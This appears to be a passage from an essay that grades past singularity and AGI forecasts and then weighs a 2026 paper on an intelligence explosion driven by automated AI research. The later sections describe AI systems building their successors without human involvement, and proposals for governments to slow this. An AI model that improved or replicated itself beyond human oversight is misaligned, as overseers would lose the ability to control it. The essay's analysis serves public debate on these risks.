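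Vinge's defenders could still dispute that his thirty-year deadline failed, because in his abstract he predicted only "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. If somebody one day built such an intelligence on the computers of 2023, his defenders could say that the means had existed by the deadline. That defence does not cover the body of the essay, where he predicted the intelligence itself. Vinge also wrote that hardware levelling off in the early 2000s would be a sign that no singularity was possible, but this did not happen. Processors stopped getting much faster at single tasks around 2005, but total computing power kept growing through parallel chips.

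Kurzweil also made smaller predictions that are easier to check. His formula implied that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023. That year Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card cost around $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³. This is roughly a two-hundredth of what he expected, but half of the 10¹⁴ or so that Moravec's comparison with the retina suggests for the whole brain. The three-dimensional circuits Kurzweil expected after 2019 have arrived only in part. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but processors went on shrinking.

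According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. Anyone grading a long list of predictions has a lot of freedom, because many are partly true and the grader has to decide how true each one is.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the predictions that professional AI researchers made in the 2016 survey. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would transcribe speech as well as people by 2026, and this had happened by 2022. They did not expect a program to match the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition until 2051, or to prove theorems worthy of a top journal until 2066. Programs already match the best Putnam competitors, about 25 years earlier than predicted. The researchers' dates for mathematics were much too late, whereas Yudkowsky and Goertzel expected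 too much too soon.

### An enthusiast who marked his own prediction

Michael Bukatin was one of the few who publicly revisited a date they had given. On 25 December 2010, in *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a page on a Brandeis University web server, he recalled a "gut-feeling estimate" from around 1998 that technology would reach the level necessary for the singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. He had noticed that people tended to push their dates back as the time came closer, and he decided to stick to his.

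He argued that if ordinary digital computers could run a general AI at all, people already had nearly everything they needed to build one. Small teams could now quickly assemble software from parts written in different languages. Free tools such as the statistical language R had opened machine learning beyond a small group of specialists, and mathematical software was improving quickly. He expected these trends together to lead to programs that could write programs, and he thought there was already enough computing power.

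This case is better argued than "gut feeling" suggests, but it has the gap that Armstrong and Sotala criticized. Bukatin listed tools that make grind easier but did not show that only grind remained.

On 5 May 2020 he added a note: "Obviously, the singularity had not happened yet." He wrote that the deep learning revolution had happened, and dated it loosely to a December 2012 paper on recognising images with a large neural network. That date falls within his predicted window, and he could have claimed a partial success because his prediction concerned the level of technology, not the singularity itself. Instead he wrote that progress had been too slow in programs that write programs and programs that learn how to learn, and that there were no artificial software engineers or researchers yet.

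In December 2022 he wrote that a second revolution, in GPT-3 and similar language models, had begun a few weeks after his previous note. Programs could now write reasonable code from a description in words, and "we might be really, really close now". He was as optimistic as he had been in 2010, but his 2020 note had named two developments that outsiders could look for, and both have partly happened.

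### An intelligence explosion as a mainstream worry

By August 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, was reporting that AI systems did 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. AI also wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report. These figures are the company's own measurements.

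The figures come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which takes up Good's old idea. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, who led the AAAI panel that expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion in 2009. They signed as individuals, though several work for companies whose value depends on how powerful people expect AI to become.

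They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced systems. Once AI programs reach expert level, a single company could run enough copies on the computers it already owns to do the work of millions more researchers. Those copies would help build better systems, which would help build better ones in turn. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports their estimate that, if nothing gets in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. They say the explosion has not begun, but the newest systems are probably close to the turning point.

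The argument is much the same one that Yudkowsky and Hanson had in 1998, with data in place of some of the analogies. Hanson's objection that engineers use up the easiest improvements first is now called diminishing returns. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome this and other frictions. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) puts more weight on the paper's caveat that limited hardware, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent the process.

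A sceptic can read the same numbers less dramatically. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent cannot continue at that rate, because it would reach 676 per cent by January 2027. The effect of 26 per cent is also modest. If AI does about a quarter of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90 per cent of the work, so the speed of research depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. However, this calculation assumes that research always needs the same mix of tasks. If companies can get more out of the tasks AI does, the gain will be larger.

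Training time is another obstacle. Exame reports that a large model takes three months or more to train, so a year's progress every five weeks would have to come from shorter runs or from improvements to existing models. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that, however large the improvements become, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Yudkowsky's four-year sum of 1996 had rounds that shrank in this way. But an explosion need not be infinite to matter. If each three-month round doubled a system's abilities, they would grow sixteenfold in a year.

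Many specialists still doubt that any of this is near. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI around 2050. Others have gone back to giving dates. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote in May that he had reluctantly concluded there was a 60 per cent or greater chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI has set a target of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, much as Yudkowsky set a target of 2010. Clark's statement is easier to check than OpenAI's because it gives a probability as well as a deadline, though "plausibly" leaves room for argument.

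It is now easier to argue that others, at least, have met Goertzel's condition that people should "really, really try." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI, far more than Webmind ever had. The money has gone mostly to neural networks, so Goertzel's own design is still untested.

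Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the end of Vinge's range, 2030, have therefore not yet passed. In the October 2026 poll by Cybernews, more than a fifth of the researchers thought that AGI already existed, so people will probably disagree about what counts as AGI. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test at least has agreed terms.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and international agreements to slow the work if necessary. If governments did this and no singularity had happened by the end of 2030, Vinge's admirers could say that the technology had been ready and the law had held it back. That defence would contradict Vinge's 1993 claim that nobody could prevent a singularity if one was possible.
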